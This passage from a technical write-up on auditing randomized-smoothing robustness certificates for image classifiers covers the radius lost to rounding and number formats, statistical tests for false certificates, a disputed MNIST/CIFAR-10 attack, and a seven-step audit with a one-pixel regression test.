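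However, this calculation assumes that the deployed system adds noise to the attacker's input y without rounding y first. That requires a separate set of thresholds for each coordinate, which is the slow computation that rounding was meant to avoid. If the system rounds y to a grid point y′, the prediction depends on the distance between the two rounded inputs:

‖y′ − x′‖ ≤ ‖y′ − y‖ + ‖y − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖y − x‖ + √d/q.

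The loss therefore doubles, to 0.055 for CIFAR-10 and 0.388 for ImageNet.

Voráček and Hein give 0.055 for CIFAR-10 next to the formula for a single rounding, √(3072 × 1/2000²), which equals about 0.028. Replacing 2000 with 1000 gives 0.055, the loss for two roundings. The printed number is therefore correct for a deployed system that rounds its inputs, although the accompanying text discusses only the rounding of x.

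An issuer can recover part of the loss by measuring how far rounding actually moved x. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, this distance is typically about 0.016 for CIFAR-10 and 0.112 for ImageNet. The issuer still has to assume the worst case for the second rounding, because the attacker chooses y.

For the first CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, a radius loss of 0.055 would reduce certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 74.6% to about 71%. For the first ImageNet network with σ = 0.5, a loss of 0.388 would reduce it at radius 0.5 from 50.9% to about 44%. These estimates interpolate between the published radii and assume that the networks are equally accurate on inputs from the finer grid.

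The loss shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. With q = 10,000 and two roundings, it is 0.0055 for CIFAR-10 and 0.039 for ImageNet. The table then needs about 140,000 thresholds, which would have to be computed only once, in seven to nine hours.

Voráček and Hein's other option keeps the full radius by computing the thresholds separately for every coordinate of x. With the usual range and 256-level spacing, a CIFAR-10 image would need about 10 million thresholds. At the speed of their SymPy code, computing them would take about three weeks per image. A two-level quantizer would need one threshold per coordinate and take about ten minutes per image, but each colour value in the network's noisy input images would then be either high or low. They did not test how accurate a network would be on such images.

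### The loss from each safeguard

Some safeguards reduce the certified radius only because they provide a stronger guarantee. For example, an issuer who wants an α of 0.001 to cover a whole test set of 500 images can certify each image with α = 0.000002, even if the images share their noise. The reduction is small, consistent with the finding by Cohen and colleagues that certified accuracy on ImageNet is not very sensitive to α.

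Running the deployed network in another number format can cause a much larger loss. The table below shows the loss for Ugare and colleagues' disagreement bounds of 0.006 to 0.01.

It gives each loss for a lower bound of p = 0.95 (full radius 1.645σ) and for a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies (full radius 3.81σ). Losses without σ are distances on the 0–1 pixel scale. The coarse-rounding repair is there only for comparison, because it isn't fully sound.

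| Safeguard | Loss at p = 0.95 | Loss for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold table with a matching quantizer | None in the formula | None in the formula |
| Counting one ambiguous copy against class A (at most about 1 in 260,000 ImageNet certificates) | 0.0001σ | 0.07σ |
| Rounding p and the radius down in double precision | Negligible | About 10⁻¹²σ |
| Rounding the printed radius down to two decimals | Up to 0.01 | Up to 0.01 |
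| One α of 0.001 for 500 images together | 0.01σ | 0.16σ |
| Correction for a deployed network in another number format | 0.06σ to 0.09σ | 1.3σ to 1.5σ |
| Rounding real-valued CIFAR-10 inputs to 1/1000, at certification and deployment | Up to 0.055 | Up to 0.055 |
| Rounding real-valued ImageNet inputs to 1/1000, at certification and deployment | Up to 0.388 | Up to 0.388 |
| Coarse-rounding repair on ImageNet, for comparison | 0.74σ | 2.74σ |

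## Telling a false certificate from sampling error

Most published smoothing certificates come from the standard procedure, so an auditor may have to judge whether a particular one is false. Finding a nearby image that the deployed system once classified differently doesn't prove that it is, because the system classifies by a vote over random noise, and the result sometimes changes by chance.

### What counts as proof

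A certificate for class A at an input x is false if, at some point x₁ within the certified radius, the base classifier is more likely to return another class B than A under fresh noise. The auditor therefore has to establish that x₁ lies inside the radius and that B's true probability there is higher than A's. One vote over noise samples only estimates these probabilities.

When x₁ lies close to the edge of the certified ball, the auditor should confirm that it is inside by computing the distance between the stored images x and x₁, rather than the length of the perturbation δ. Adding δ to x in floating-point arithmetic can give a point slightly further from x than the length of δ. Interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, and that bound must be below the radius.

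For the second, it's enough to show that B gets more than half the votes. If no class has a majority, the auditor can ignore copies with any other label and test whether B gets more than half of the rest.

For certificates from the sound procedure, the noise at x₁ must also have the right probabilities for x₁. The shared threshold table provides these only for points on the input grid, so a point off the grid needs its own thresholds.

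### The disputed attack

Jin and colleagues reported an attack on smoothing that seemed to find many false certificates. In the 2024 version of their paper, they trained a three-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. They kept the hidden weights and biases positive so they knew which direction to push an image to change its class. They moved each image in that direction by the certified radius, then tried 1,000 neighbouring perturbations within the radius. The attack succeeded if the majority vote changed for any of them.

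The 2022 version used different networks on all ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 neighbours for each of 1,000 images. The table shows how often the attack succeeded inside the radius from Cohen and colleagues, with α = 0.1% throughout.

| Version and data | σ | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, MNIST zeros and ones | 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 2024, MNIST zeros and ones | 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |
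| 2022, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2022, MNIST | 1 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 2022, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2022, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.2% |

If these were all false certificates, 21.11% would be more than 200 times the allowed rate. The 0.05% figure is unremarkable because it is about one image among the roughly 2,100 zeros and ones in the test set, and α alone allows two.

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the 2022 result and suggested two reasons. First, the attack seemed to rely on a bare majority vote, which can go the wrong way by chance. A convincing adversarial example needs a gap in votes between the two classes that is too large for chance to explain. Second, the search evaluated the smoothed classifier many times for each image, and with enough tries, some vote will go the wrong way by chance.

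Suppose class A's true share of the votes is 65% at every neighbour. A vote over 100 noisy copies has about a 0.07% chance of going against A, but 1,000 independent votes have about a 52% chance of including at least one such result. With 10,000 copies per vote, even 1,000 votes would practically never include one.

Rounding errors in the radius don't shrink when the issuer draws more noisy copies, so the fall in the MNIST rates suggests that most of the successes came from sampling error. Heavier noise also makes more votes close, which fits the much higher rates at σ = 7.

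The trend isn't conclusive, though, because the CIFAR-10 rates rose. More samples also give a larger certified radius, which moves the search closer to the true boundary. If the vote at x is fairly close and the boundary is nearly flat, class A typically leads at the edge of the ball by about three standard errors, whatever the sample size. Class A then loses a vote with the same number of copies about once in 1,000 tries, so a search with 1,000 tries finds such a loss more often than not. Sampling error can therefore produce a rate that stays level or rises.

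The size of the perturbations is better evidence. In exact arithmetic, the smoothed classifier's vote share can change by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance. One altered digit in the 2022 version was about 0.00000006 inside its certified radius. With σ = 0.5, moving it that far could change the vote share by at most 0.00000005, which is too small to detect in a vote over 10,000 copies, so a tiny overestimate of the radius can't explain why a vote changed.

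The neighbours also differ only in their last digits. For an ordinary network they are practically the same image, so the search amounts to repeating one vote until it fails. Rounding when the noise is added could make F distinguish between neighbours, as happens in the one-pixel counterexample, but the attack wasn't designed to exploit this, and nobody has shown that it affects these networks.

The 2024 version doesn't answer the objections. It still uses a majority vote and many tries per image, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge not studying how the success rate relates to the probability that a certificate is sound. They had already warned readers to be careful with the smoothing results because of the failure probability. Their attacks on linear classifiers don't have this problem, since those classifiers involve no sampling.

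### A test that allows for luck

An auditor who searches 1,000 candidates can keep the total chance of a false alarm at 0.001 by allowing each one a chance of 0.001/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Hoeffding's inequality then requires class B to win at least this share of n votes:

½ + √(ln(10⁶) / 2n).

The required vote share is 50.83% for n = 100,000 and 76.3% for n = 100, so 51 votes out of 100 are far too few.

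It's usually better for the auditor to search first, using any method to choose the most promising candidate, and then test only that candidate on fresh noise. The earlier tries don't affect the test's validity, because they had no influence on the new votes. The table gives the share that B needs under each approach, using Hoeffding's bound or the exact binomial distribution.

| Noisy copies | 1,000 candidates, Hoeffding | 1,000 candidates, exact | One retest, Hoeffding | One retest, exact |
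|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.3% | 74% | 68.6% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 52.63% | 52.4% | 51.86% | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 50.83% | 50.75% | 50.59% | 50.49% |

Retesting also saves time. Testing 1,000 candidates with 100,000 copies each takes 100 million runs of F, or about 2.7 hours for one CIFAR-10 image at the speed Voráček and Hein measured. Searching with 100 copies per candidate and then retesting one candidate with 100,000 takes 200,000 runs, or about 20 seconds.

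The auditor may not keep retesting until B wins, because each retest adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing many images does the same, so an auditor who retests one candidate for each of 1,000 images needs the stricter thresholds for 1,000 candidates to keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.001.

The one-pixel counterexample easily passes the strictest threshold for 100,000 copies, which is 50.83%. At pixel value 0, class 0 gets 54% of the votes.

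### Bad luck or bad arithmetic

A certificate that this test proves false may still be the result of sampling error, which produces a false certificate with probability at most α. CERTIFY may by chance have drawn 100,000 noisy copies that overrepresent class A.

The auditor can check whether sampling error caused the false certificate by certifying x again with fresh noise. If the procedure is sound, the new radius will exceed the distance d to the confirmed counterexample with probability at most 0.001. If it exceeds d, numerical error or a programming mistake is a much more likely explanation than a second unlucky sample. In the one-pixel counterexample, the procedure returns the false radius every time.

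For a test set, the auditor can count the confirmed false certificates. If the noise is independent for each of 1,000 images and α = 0.001, a sound procedure would produce six or more false certificates with a probability of about 0.0006. If the images share their noise, the auditor should repeat the certification with new noise before drawing a conclusion.

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that the certificate is true. In the 2022 experiments by Jin and colleagues, a standard gradient attack found adversarial examples outside the certified radius for 4% to 28% of images, but none inside it. The same attack would probably miss a false certificate that depends on the last digits of the noisy pixels, because gradients give no information about them, so the auditor also needs to examine the procedure.

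### An audit in seven steps

The following order matches the computation, so the auditor settles each step before relying on it in the next.

1. **Input grid.** The input specification should state which values a coordinate can take, and whether the radius applies before or after resizing and other preprocessing. The auditor can run the preprocessing on test images and count the distinct values. An 8-bit colour channel should have at most 256. Thousands of values mean that the program resized the image without rounding it again, and the certificate must subtract the distance lost to rounding.

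2. **Where rounding happens.** The source code should add integer noise to integer pixels, clip the sum, and only then convert it to a fraction. The auditor can test every combination. With 256 pixel values and 3,571 noise values there are about 914,000 pairs, and all pairs with the same clipped sum must reach F as exactly the same number.

3. **Sampler and bit source.** The issuer should provide the threshold table and the code that computed it, so that the auditor can recompute the table with interval arithmetic. The 8-bit example with twelve ambiguous draws checks the lookup. For the random bits, the auditor needs documentation of a cryptographically secure generator, not just a list of passed statistical tests. The issuer should commit to the network and the images before the auditor supplies a secret random seed. This also prevents the issuer from trying many seeds and reporting the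 best result.

4. **Batch independence.** The auditor can place the same noisy copy in different positions and among different companions, with the batch size fixed, and check that its scores are identical bit for bit. Tests can't rule out every kind of dependence. The classifier that changes its answer after a million calls would pass any shorter test, so the auditor also has to read the code for stored state.

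5. **The confidence bound.** The log should contain the count for class A, the total number of copies n and α, and show that the program chose A using a separate batch. The total must include any ambiguous copies. The auditor can then check the binomial tail directly. The certification plan should fix n in advance, because the log of a finished run may not reveal that someone drew more samples after a disappointing result.

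6. **Rounding of the radius.** The auditor should check the number that the certificate prints, not the one in memory. An upper bound on Φ(R/σ) must be no greater than the accepted lower bound p.

7. **The deployed predictor.** The deployment record should list the same network file, σ, quantizer, number format and batch size as the certificate. The auditor can save a set of noisy images and their labels from certification, run them on the deployed hardware, and compare. If any labels differ, the issuer must correct the radius for disagreement or certify the deployed version. The auditor should also confirm that the system draws fresh noise for each prediction and abstains when the vote is too close.

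A classifier whose true radius is known can test several of these steps together. Suppose F returns A when one chosen noisy pixel is at most 200 levels, and the original pixel is 100. Rounding puts the boundary at 200.5, so the true radius is 100.5 levels, or about 0.394. With σ = 0.25, class A gets about 94% of the votes. In 100,000 certifications with α = 0.001, at most about 100 radii should exceed 0.394. If the code passes 2α to a function that expects α, about 200 will. F needs just one pixel, so generating the noise takes about 12 minutes on the GPU used for the earlier timings.

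Most of the audit depends on access to code and records. Cullen and colleagues argue that certification software should be open enough for outsiders to audit, and recommend OpenDP as a model. OpenDP is a shared library for differential privacy whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. With a similar library for smoothing, auditors could examine the sampler and the statistics once instead of separately for each issuer. Cullen and colleagues also point to VNN-COMP, which compares network verifiers in prescribed computing environments, but the competition doesn't include randomized smoothing.

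They advise issuers to give certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because a certified radius helps an attacker decide where to search. An issuer can still publish the code while restricting the results for individual images.

### The one-line counterexample as a regression test

The one-pixel classifier F_a = [(x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x] is a useful regression test to rerun whenever the software changes. The test replaces the network with F_a, sets a = 210/255, and certifies the pixel with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. Standard smoothing with the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a radius of about 1.9, while the sound procedure gives about 0.6. The distance from the pixel to value 0 is 0.82. The test fails if the radius exceeds this distance and the vote at 0 favours class 0.

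F_a must use the same number format as the noisy image, or the test could pass on an unsound program. The developer should first run the test on ordinary smoothing code in the same format and confirm that the code fails.

A pass shows only that F_a no longer gets this false certificate. Another classifier might still detect traces that F_a misses, especially if the program changes precision between the addition and the network. The coarse-rounding repair would also pass, even though its noise still comes from a library sampler. The test would also not detect a predictable seed, dependence between images in a batch, or a radius rounded up in the final report.
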